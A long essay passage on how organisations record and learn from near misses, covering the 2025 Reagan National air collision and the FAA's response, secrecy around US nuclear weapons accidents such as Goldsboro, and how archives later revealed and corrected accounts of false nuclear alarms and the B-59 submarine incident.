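Reviewing encounters requires a threshold for which ones to investigate. One analyst could examine two encounters a month, but nobody could investigate 390 individually. If the threshold is too low, people stop paying attention. The tower already had an alarm that warned controllers when aircraft were getting too close, but researchers cited by Homendy estimated that 81% to 87% of such alarms were a nuisance. In the half hour before the collision, the alarm could be heard behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, including the one in which he asked the helicopter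 crew whether they could see the jet.

The threshold should also measure danger, not just whether someone broke a rule. Otherwise, the FAA's reviewers would still have dismissed many of the closest encounters. Perhaps reviewers should examine every very close encounter and use the larger count to look for changes in the overall rate.

Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without these counts. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, the tower's helicopter working group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and repeated the suggestion in later years. Members recalled that senior managers did not explain why nothing happened. The group also wanted to mark danger areas on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because it used such markings only for hazards on the ground.

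The people who worked at the airport had identified the dangerous stretch of river more than a decade earlier, which weakens the objection that the danger is obvious only in hindsight. The objection still has some basis, because investigators knew where to look and one common measure made the airport seem safer than average. A better database might have strengthened the workers' case, but managers could still have ignored it. Ignoring it would have been harder if a rule had required managers to fix the problem or explain in writing, by a set date, why they wouldn't.

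The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, accepted much of this criticism. In his 2026 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*, he said the issue "was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it. That fairly describes the FAA, but the Army and PSA lacked data they could have used. The NTSB's probable cause statement, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, includes the FAA's failures to review "available data" and to act on recommendations.

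The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport within two days of the collision, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts. It also reduced hourly arrivals. It found that other busy airports also relied on visual separation where this wasn't safe enough. In March 2026 it told controllers to stop using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around the country's busier airports and to use radar to keep them apart.

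The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, but cannot enforce them. In September 2026 it judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*. A National Academies committee later found that the FAA hadn't consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its remedies worked. AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* reports that the committee wants Congress to order a public study of safety and capacity at the airport before allowing more flights there.

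## How secrecy hid nuclear near misses from those who could have learned from them

At Reagan National, several organisations had records of close encounters but made little use of them. In the American nuclear forces, people often recorded what had gone wrong, and some experts studied it closely, but secrecy kept the records from others who needed them. One reason was compartmentation, the practice of restricting secret information to those judged to need it for their own task. Official definitions also left out many dangerous events, and military commands had their own reasons to keep quiet.

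### The accident list that Sandia's engineers never saw

A secret 225-page Defense Department document, apparently from October 1967, listed about 1,000 accidents and incidents involving nuclear weapons over the previous ten years. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act while writing his book *Command and Control* (2013). He showed it to Bob Peurifoy, a former director of nuclear weapons development at Sandia, and Bill Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department. Neither had seen it. Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, reports that both men had never heard of many of the events and were greatly upset to read about them.

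Both had worked on secret weapons for decades, so security clearance probably wasn't the obstacle. The armed services handled the weapons and reported the accidents, while Sandia worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a separate civilian agency. Someone in the Defense Department would have had to decide that Sandia's engineers needed the list. But an official who doesn't design weapons may not know which details matter to designers. In 1960 the physicist Harold Agnew, later director of the Los Alamos laboratory, watched a crew at a NATO base pull the arming wires out of an atomic bomb as they unloaded it. The crew were casual about it, although pulling the wires started the bomb's arming sequence. Schlosser says people rarely wrote such mistakes down, so even the long list must be incomplete.

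Some accident information did pass from the services to Sandia. Sandia's staff took part in accident investigations and understood some failures in great detail, but they lacked a full count of how often things went wrong, so they couldn't estimate the rate of initiating events. Carl Carlson had asked in 1959 for a regular channel for accident data, but the National Security Archive could not establish whether the Defense Department ever created one.

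Senior officials could be badly informed too. President Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs were optimistic about the safety of American weapons when they spoke to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. They didn't know that bombs with the nuclear material sealed inside, which carried new risks, were about to enter service. The officer who later briefed Eisenhower on these bombs, in August 1958, said that with proper controls the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

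### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand

The Pentagon's public list has 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, which the military calls "Broken Arrows". Schlosser's research produced much larger numbers. Besides the document with about 1,000 entries, Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* reports at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents. Schlosser's book cites a Sandia study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in significant accidents and incidents by March 1968.

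| Count | Period | Events | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Broken Arrows | 1950–1980 | 32 | Accidents that caused an unauthorised launch or jettison, a fire, an explosion or a release of radioactivity |
| Figure given by Truthdig | 1950–1968 | At least 700, with 1,250 weapons | "Significant" accidents and incidents |
| Defense Department document | 1957–1967 | About 1,000 | Accidents and incidents, many of them trivial |

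These figures differ because they count different things, and the largest doesn't mean that the United States nearly had a thousand nuclear explosions. Events are on the Broken Arrow list because of the damage they did, not because of how close they came to something worse. By Schlosser's count, 16 of the 32 could not have led to a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear material in it.

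Some events that could have led to a nuclear detonation don't meet the definition of a Broken Arrow. In the spring of 1960, a crew unloaded a nuclear weapon from a Navy aircraft with its X-unit fully charged. The X-unit supplies the electricity that fires the detonators, so the weapon was ready to explode. But nothing burned, fell or leaked, so the event didn't count as a Broken Arrow. A lightning strike on a nuclear missile wouldn't count either. A definition based on damage has outcome bias, so treating the 32 accidents as a list of near misses includes events that weren't near misses and leaves out some that were.

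### Reputation and the alert force

Narrow definitions don't explain every omission. In January 1961, about a week before the Goldsboro crash, a pilot started the engines of an American fighter at Lakenheath, in eastern England, and the fuel tanks under its wings dropped off by mistake. They burst on the runway and caught fire, and the flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's conventional explosives could detonate. A fire involving a nuclear weapon should have qualified as a Broken Arrow, but Schlosser says that the American and British governments both denied the accident had happened, and that accidents overseas were easier to hide.

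Military commanders also had an operational reason to avoid publicity. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, kept some nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. Carlson's 1959 study warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could provoke a public reaction "leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". An officer who believed that the B-52 flights prevented nuclear war could sincerely regard bad publicity about them as a danger to the country.

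Pride also played a part. Stevens (2001) later gave a long internal account of Sandia's safety work in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. According to a summary by the National Security Archive (2022), Sandia had developed devices that would complete a weapon's arming circuits only if they sensed the conditions of a real launch or flight. Sandia's staff called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

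The arguments became more serious in 1974, when Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and that the government should retire or modify them. Sandia's staff toured with a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Stevens recalled that senior defence officials were so angry that "their comments defied reason", and that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly responded by delaying. Stevens took part in these disputes and names people he had quarrelled with, so his opponents might have described the meetings differently. But the officials who resisted were responsible for the stockpile, and accepting Sandia's argument would have meant admitting that they had kept unsafe weapons on alert.

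### Volk Field and the missile test

Even without secrecy between them, military units could be dangerously unaware of what other units were doing. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off.

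The intruder at Duluth had been a bear, but the pilots knew that there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. Staff at Volk Field contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake as the aircraft were starting down the runway. An officer drove a car towards them, flashing its lights, and they stopped.

A take-off would not by itself have started a nuclear war, but the pilots would have been carrying nuclear weapons and looking for enemy bombers while SAC had many of its own bombers in the air. A pilot who didn't know the SAC bombers' routes could have mistaken one for an intruder. The wiring fault was the initiating event, and the lack of shared information made it more dangerous because the pilots could not know that the emergency involved a fence two hundred miles away.

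The next day, the military test-fired a Titan II missile from Florida without telling the operators of a warning radar at Moorestown, New Jersey. The operators were alarmed until they plotted its course and saw that it wasn't heading for the United States. The testers had kept to their own task, as compartmentation encourages, and had apparently not considered who else would see the launch. In this case the military did learn, and ordered that warning sites be told about tests in advance.

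### What happened at Goldsboro

The B-52 that crashed near Goldsboro was on one of SAC's airborne alert flights, carrying two hydrogen bombs. Each had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. On the night of 23 January 1961, the B-52 was refuelling in the air when the tanker's crew noticed a leak from the bomber's right wing. The bomber lost more than 5,400 gallons of fuel in under three minutes and turned back towards its base, according to *Brush with Catastrophe*, an account for the US National Archives (Hancock, 2021). The uneven load made the aircraft increasingly hard to control. The right wing came off, and the commander ordered the crew to abandon the aircraft.

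*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses Sandia's records to explain what happened to the first bomb. A pin, which the crew could pull out with a cord from the cockpit, kept the bomb's generator off. The aircraft pulled out the pin as it twisted apart, and the bomb's fall from the bay switched on the generator. Pressure switches operated as they would have over a target, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch in its nose sent the signal to fire. The bomb didn't explode because the crew had never moved the ready/safe switch, which they controlled from the cockpit, from "safe".

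The second bomb's parachute didn't open, and the bomb broke up in a muddy field. Accounts disagree about basic facts. Hancock gives its depth as more than 180 feet, while Drollette's notes put it at almost 20 feet. A secret Sandia review from 1987 stated that its conventional explosives had detonated, but Hancock reports that the recovery team dug up explosives and 92 detonators, which makes a full detonation unlikely. The team never found the part that contained the bomb's fusion stage, and the government acquired rights over the land to stop anyone digging there.

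Sandia's engineers had worked out most of this by February 1961. They were worried about the cords, which the services had already begun to remove, and recommended removing them faster from bombs of this family that flew on airborne alert. So compartmentation didn't keep the Goldsboro crash secret from the weapon designers. Robert McNamara knew about it too, and in 1963 he cited it in a private meeting to argue against giving anyone advance authority to use nuclear weapons without the president.

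According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US nearly nuked North Carolina*, the military publicly insisted for years that the bombs had never been in danger of detonating. But in a 1962 book, the physicist Ralph Lapp claimed that five of the six safety devices on one bomb had failed. McNamara said in 1983 that the bomb had gone through six of seven steps toward detonation. The main claim was therefore public within about a year of the crash, but outsiders couldn't check it against Sandia's reports.

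In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, assessed Lapp's account in a secret memo. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* (2013) gives the memo's title as "Goldsboro Revisited or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-bomb". Jones found several errors in Lapp's version, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed with the main point that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit could credibly have armed the bomb as the aircraft broke up, and that a nuclear explosion could have followed. KVPR's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* reports that he concluded this type of bomb had not been safe enough for airborne alert.

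By then the flights had stopped, but they had continued for seven years after Goldsboro. They ended after two more B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed and spread plutonium, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Those accidents caused diplomatic trouble that the United States couldn't avoid and prompted a wider review of weapon safety. Secrecy about Goldsboro may have helped the flights last that long, although the growing number of long-range missiles had also made them less necessary by 1968.

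Schlosser obtained Jones's memo through a freedom of information request, and the *Guardian* published it in September 2013, 52 years after the crash.

### How close the bomb came

Maggelet (2013), who has co-written a book on nuclear weapons accidents, disagrees with Jones's conclusion. In *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, written before Jones's memo became public, he argues that neither bomb came close to exploding. Crew members in two separate positions had to complete at least 19 checklist steps to prepare and drop a bomb. The ready/safe switch needed a particular voltage from the aircraft for a particular time, and the bomb's own batteries couldn't turn it. Maggelet adds that two other safety switches still blocked current. He later read the memo and did not change his mind.

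His account shows that the bomb needed more than a stray spark to detonate. But counting the steps on a checklist can overstate the number of independent safeguards, because the crash itself carried out some of the crew's steps, such as pulling the pin. Part of his argument also concerns the second bomb, whose high-voltage battery never came on, whereas Sandia's engineers considered the first bomb the close call. The two further switches matter more, because there were up to three real barriers if those switches could have stopped the bomb on their own, but only one, as Jones thought, if they would have operated automatically once the ready/safe switch moved to "arm".

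The two sides reach different conclusions but give similar counts of how often the ready/safe switch failed. An internal Sandia film mentions some 30 occasions when this type of switch operated unintentionally. Maggelet counts about three dozen accidental "arming" incidents, caused by short circuits, damaged connectors or crew mistakes. He finds them reassuring because the rest of the bomb's firing system was never ready. At Goldsboro, though, much of the rest of the sequence had run. A disaster required both kinds of failure in the same bomb, and each had happened separately.

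The documents show that the first bomb went through most of its arming sequence, that the ready/safe switch stopped it, and that such switches had failed elsewhere. They don't show how likely the switch was to fail that night. A probability can't be calculated from 30 failures because nobody knows how many times such switches had been in a position to fail. In the Sandia film, an engineer observes that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say that all but one switch operated. Both descriptions are true, but only the second would lead anyone to examine the switch more closely.

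### Why Sagan thought organisations couldn't learn enough

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, revealed many of these incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched formerly secret archives, mainly American military ones, and concentrated on the Cuban missile crisis, the crash at Thule and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. He treated nuclear weapons as a hard test for pessimists about safety, because the organisations that control them have as strong a reason as any to prevent accidents.

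Sagan built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents eventually. In a conference abstract also called *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why this applies to nuclear weapons. The organisations are so complex that extra safety devices often introduce hidden weaknesses. Their parts are so closely connected that one failure quickly causes others. Their members also have their own interests, which limit what they learn from accidents and near misses.

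To guard against false alarms, Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying near the missile warning radar at Thule. If the station suddenly went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the B-52 on this mission, which was carrying hydrogen bombs, crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the station, or if one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as in a Soviet attack, and could have mistaken the accident for one.

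Sagan argued that the causes of a near miss are often ambiguous, so people can choose the explanation that suits them. Leaders may blame a junior operator to avoid blaming their own design or policy. Operators who expect this have a reason not to report. Secrecy then prevents outsiders from challenging the official explanation and keeps one part of the organisation from learning what has happened in another. Secrecy combined with self-interest matters more than secrecy alone, because a command with something to lose has more reason to misuse its control of the records, and that control makes it easier for the command to protect itself.

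### The case for high reliability

Sagan was arguing against a group of researchers that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick. They studied how some organisations that do dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, have very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the theory, quotes Sagan's fair summary of their view. They accepted that people aren't perfectly rational, but believed that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

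On a carrier, leaders put safety first, several people check the same thing, crews train constantly, and a junior sailor can stop a landing. In a well-known case, a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship's aircraft landed elsewhere until the crew found the tool. The next day, officers commended the sailor in a formal ceremony for reporting his mistake, even though it had stopped the ship's work and a military organisation has good reason to value its reputation.

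Nuclear forces have many of the same strengths. They can select their staff, drill them and require two people for any critical action. The United States has handled tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without an accidental nuclear explosion. Even Schlosser partly credits the skill of the engineers and the discipline of the armed services, though he thinks luck was also necessary. The list of 1,000 incidents can also support the case that these forces managed the risk well. As with reports to NASA, a long list may show that people were willing to record small mistakes. A force that wanted to hide everything would not have kept one, and Sagan himself depended on records the military had made.

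Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider the high-reliability researchers' findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One difference is that an aircraft carrier's crew launches and recovers aircraft many times a day and sees the result each time. Nobody can practise a nuclear accident this way, so nuclear forces depend more on reports of rare events elsewhere.

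Sagan's opponents explain well why individual crews were so careful, but Sagan better explains why lessons didn't pass between organisations. Sandia's own safety chiefs never saw the accident list, which is strong evidence for his explanation. This evidence doesn't prove that an accidental explosion was likely, because Sagan went looking for near misses, and such a search can't show how often the safeguards worked without trouble.

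### What secrecy protects

Some of this information is dangerous, because details of how a bomb arms itself could help someone set off a stolen one, and details of alert flights could help an enemy attack them. Stevens himself worried in 1961 that the manuals for military staff explained the weapons so thoroughly that a disloyal insider could learn how to get around the controls. He recommended leaving out unnecessary details and giving the manuals to fewer people.

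A fault in the Polaris A-3, a submarine-launched missile, shows why secrecy can be essential for a time. A safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a missile by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits. Publishing this before the Navy had fixed it would have shown thousands of sailors how to do it. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought they weren't enough. A senior defence official agreed, and the Navy had to make further changes that cost millions of dollars.

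Other secret reviews also led to improvements. Safety experts decided that it was too easy to arm a bomb on a B-52 and had a second switch installed in a separate part of the cockpit, so that one person could no longer do it alone. In the 1980s Stevens formally dissented from the Army's plans for the Pershing II missile because its launch exercises ran the countdown to one second before take-off. He feared that someone could turn an exercise into a real launch. An Army captain, John Wagner, solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that required a coded signal.

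In both the Polaris and Pershing cases, someone outside the service that operated the missile could see the details and record an objection. The proposed changes also left the missiles in service. Secret review worked less well when the remedy was to take a weapon off alert. Experts had doubts about the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile carried by B-52s, and Stevens described how senior officials evaded their questions in the late 1980s. The officials relented only after Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the problem. In 1990 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

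Officials could have told the public that a safety switch had been the last barrier at Goldsboro without explaining how to defeat it, and could have given Sandia's engineers every detail in secret. Stevens wanted his history of these events to reach as many government weapons specialists as possible, so he wrote it for the lowest level of restriction, but Sandia gave it a higher one. He then prepared a shorter version, which the Department of Energy also classified as secret. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published a censored copy in November 2022.

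## How archives bring nuclear near misses to light and correct the stories

Stevens's history took more than eight years to come out, even though the National Security Archive, a private research institute at George Washington University, knew exactly which document it wanted. Historians often don't know what to ask for. They have learned of some nuclear near misses from a single veteran's memory, and of others from notes in a president's papers. Since the 1990s, these sources have added many events to the public record and let historians check some famous stories, several of which have turned out to be weaker than people thought.

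### Routes out of secrecy

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from an American government agency, but the agency can withhold whatever is still properly classified. Many of the documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection on false warnings of Soviet attack, came from such requests. The State Department released cables and records of internal arguments. The Defense Department released memos to the president, but redacted one so heavily that the Archive appealed.

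Requesters also have to find the right agency. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning* describes a request for records of the false alarm of 3 June 1980. Most agencies replied that they had no records. The Pentagon suggested the National Archives, which released 24 pages after nearly two years and another 14 a year later.

Someone who can name a document can instead ask for a mandatory declassification review. If the agency refuses, the requester can eventually appeal to a panel from several agencies, which can overrule the agency. The process is slow, but it suits a single important report that an agency doesn't want to release.

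Under presidential orders dating from 1995, historically valuable records are supposed to become public after 25 years without anyone requesting them, unless an agency claims an exemption, for example for war plans still in use. Information about nuclear weapon design comes under a separate law and has no time limit. In practice, releases run late. A White House memo about a false warning in October 1979 carried a review date of October 1999, but the government didn't clear it until November 2013.

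That memo came from the Jimmy Carter Presidential Library. Presidential libraries hold the notes that White House staff wrote to each other, often within hours of an event. Such notes tend to be franker than an agency's official account. Many of the notes on false warnings are by Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* about an emergency conference call that June. The call ended after seven minutes, when the military found a computer mistake in one of its warning radars. The government declassified the note 35 years later.

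The State Department also publishes an official series of historical documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Its editors can find records that outsiders wouldn't know to request, but they have room for only a small selection. The law requires them to publish within 30 years, and they often miss the deadline. The volume on Carter's nuclear policy, which came out after about 34 years, includes *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), which describes a Soviet test launch of two missiles from near the Kuril Islands. The area where one of them might land at first appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the conference call after five minutes, once they knew both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

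Memoirs and veterans' conferences can reveal things that nobody wrote down or that a government still keeps secret. At a conference, one person's story may prompt others to add to it or dispute it. But veterans are usually recalling events from decades earlier, and they may want to defend their service or their own part in what happened.

### Why American events are easier to find

Other nuclear states offer few of these routes. Most of what the public knows about Soviet near misses comes from veterans who began to talk in the 1990s. The archives of the KGB, the Soviet security service, have never been generally open to scholars. Historians can partly make up for this by using the files of former Soviet allies such as East Germany and Czechoslovakia, though Moscow didn't tell its allies everything.

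Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and releasing a record of nearly using one would confirm it. India and Pakistan don't routinely publish their nuclear records either, so outsiders depend on events that are hard to hide and on foreign accounts. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile without a nuclear warhead into Pakistan. India acknowledged the mistake two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. The public might never have heard about it if the missile had come down inside India.

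Lewis and colleagues' list of thirteen cases includes none from China or North Korea because so little is known about incidents there. They warn that this doesn't mean none have happened. Six of the cases involved Soviet or Russian forces and four involved American forces, so the number of cases doesn't simply depend on the size of a country's archives. The difference is greater for smaller events. American records describe several false warnings that officers resolved in minutes, but only one well-known Soviet case, from 1983, is of this kind.

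### How long the public waited

| Event | First public account | How it came out | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine B-59, October 1962 | 1995, after 33 years | A crew member's interviews with a Russian journalist | Conference in Havana, 2002; another officer's talk in English, 2022 |
| Alleged launch order on Okinawa, October 1962 | 2015, after 53 years | A veteran's story in the press | Denials from other veterans, 2015 |
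| False warning, 3 October 1979 | Within about two years | A brief mention in a report to Congress | Odom's memo, released 2013, posted 2022 |
| False warning, 9 November 1979 | Within days | Leak to newspapers | Internal documents, posted from 2012 |
| False warning, 28 May 1980 | 2012, after 32 years | Freedom of information request | Detailed reconstruction, 2023 |
| False warnings, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Within days | Newspapers | Internal documents, posted from 2012 |
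| Stanislav Petrov's false alarm, September 1983 | 1990s, after about ten years | A retired commander's memoirs | Interviews with Petrov |
| Able Archer exercise, November 1983 | 1988, after five years | A defector's recollections | Advisory board report of 1990, released 2015 |

These are delays in reaching the public. The people involved often recognised the danger at once, but the discovery lag could last decades for anyone outside their organisation who might have learned from it.

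On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a falling object from space for a missile launched by a submarine. Congress and the public could have learned this much fairly soon, but a brief public mention can leave out the details needed to judge how close the call was. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, provides them. The radar reported with "high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Under the procedures, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have called Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered calling but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

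Odom had been listening since four in the morning and called it "a very chilling experience". He said he could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly, but they would have had only uncertain data. The officer was apparently sensible not to follow the procedure, but someone reviewing the procedure needed to know that he hadn't followed it. The memo had been publicly available for more than eight years when the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) drew attention to it, so secrecy wasn't the only cause of the delay.

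### Two alarms that the press explained too soon

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had left without him.

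The story leaked to newspapers within days. Pentagon officials told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and people still often repeat this explanation. But according to documents in the National Security Archive's 2012 collection, staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning displays. Four months later, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that he wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the fault, which NORAD couldn't reproduce.

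NORAD's staff also told Senator Gary Hart that they had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request had failed for lack of money. This changes the lesson, because better training might have been enough if an operator had picked up the wrong tape, whereas a separate computer would have kept any test off the live displays.

Senior officials disagreed about how seriously to take the alarm. Defense Secretary Harold Brown concluded that the system had been vindicated because people had contained and corrected the errors, according to a White House note published by the National Security Archive. State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

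Incomplete publicity also caused trouble. Sources told the *New York Times* that the warning hadn't been urgent enough to notify senior officials. They may have meant to reassure Americans, but the report worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who sent Carter a secret message about the "tremendous danger" of such errors. The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

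The next alarms came in 1980. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed them from released documents on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). At about 2:25 in the morning on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's sensors showed nothing. The displays cleared, and then one showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed 220, all supposedly already landed. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

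The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero. The faulty chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two. NORAD's design for the test therefore allowed one failed part to produce a false warning of attack. Podvig points out that this explanation doesn't quite fit every false reading, since one display showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed six on 6 June. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD hadn't been able to make the chip fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

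Podvig is more concerned with how people responded. NORAD had judged the information false by 2:40, but nine minutes later the duty officer at the Pentagon moved to a more serious kind of conference call, and the Pacific command's emergency aircraft took off. Two senators who investigated the alarm accepted the call as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that too generous, because the officer could have ended the incident much earlier. On 6 June, NORAD restored the computers' 3 June setup to find the fault. The false readings returned, and bomber crews started their engines again.

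Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Staff estimated that such data appeared two or three times a year. Without records, archives cannot show how close any of those events came to something worse.

### Brzezinski and the 3 a.m. call

Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, told the best-known story about the November 1979 alarm in his 1996 memoir, having heard it from Brzezinski. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski was going to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

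Gates's account of a call in the middle of the night doesn't fit the November alarm, which began at 10:50 in the morning in Washington. The Archive's 2012 collection follows his version and places the alarm at night. Podvig instead connects the call with 3 June 1980. The missile numbers also fit that date better, since the displays showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles that night, compared with 1,400 in November. But Gates also mentioned exercise tapes, which belong to the November alarm, so he or Brzezinski may have combined the two events.

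Odom's notes raise doubts about whether Brzezinski got such a call. According to the National Security Archive, Odom wrote after the June alarm, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". That would be an odd thing to tell Brzezinski if Odom had woken him three times that night with news of a nuclear attack. In October 1979, too, Odom had listened to the conference call and told Brzezinski about it afterwards.

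This doesn't prove that Brzezinski invented the story, because Odom could have telephoned him on 3 June and written only a short note later. A White House telephone log might settle the question. The false alarms are well documented, but it is doubtful that a false warning came within a minute of reaching the president, which is the detail that makes the story so alarming. The records show officers checking their sensors and stopping the warning at a lower level.

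### The torpedo on B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges as signals to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular account, another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to let the captain, Valentin Savitsky, fire it. At the time of the Havana conference in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

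This account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) published his recollections. Orlov remembered the captain, Savitsky, shouting "We're going to blast them now!" while the submarine was still underwater. But he said Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov's version gives Arkhipov an important part, but it doesn't quite describe one man refusing to let the others start a war.

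Other veterans place the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. In their version, American aircraft flew low over it at night, shining searchlights and firing guns. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow way down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. According to Peace News, which summarises the historian Serhii Plokhy's account, a nearby destroyer was using its signal lamp to apologise for the aircraft's behaviour.

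These accounts conflict on how far the order got. The National Security Archive reports that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, citing Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of the torpedo units, reports that Savitsky got down to the control room and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo for firing. Peace News suggests there may have been two orders, one underwater and one on the surface. None of the men who later described the second order saw what happened on the conning tower.

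Arkhipov did see it, but he said very little. In a 1997 talk in Moscow, he described the blinding lights and more than 300 shells fired around the submarine. He said the captain could have dived by instinct, and nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft was shooting at the submarine or around it. "That is war," he said. The National Security Archive adds that in war the captain was authorised to use his weapons. Arkhipov presented the dive only as a possibility and didn't mention his own role. He was also angry that a newspaper had published the story two years earlier, which he saw as part of a campaign to discredit the Soviet armed forces. His silence therefore doesn't confirm Orlov's story, but isn't good evidence against it.

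Written records from the time help only a little. The American destroyers' logs confirm that the ships signalled to the submarine and that it surfaced, but their crews couldn't know what its officers were saying. In December 1962 the Soviet commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow, probably with Arkhipov as the main writer. It mentions no incident on B-59. Russian files on the operation are still secret.

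The B-59 incident still counts as a near miss because the submarine carried a nuclear weapon and several crew members independently recalled that the captain, Savitsky, thought he was at war. Why he didn't fire remains uncertain. In Orlov's version, much of the credit goes to a safeguard, because Savitsky talked to other officers before acting. Luck mattered much more in the later version, in which a man with a searchlight happened to be in the way just as an American ship was signalling.

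### The alleged order on Okinawa

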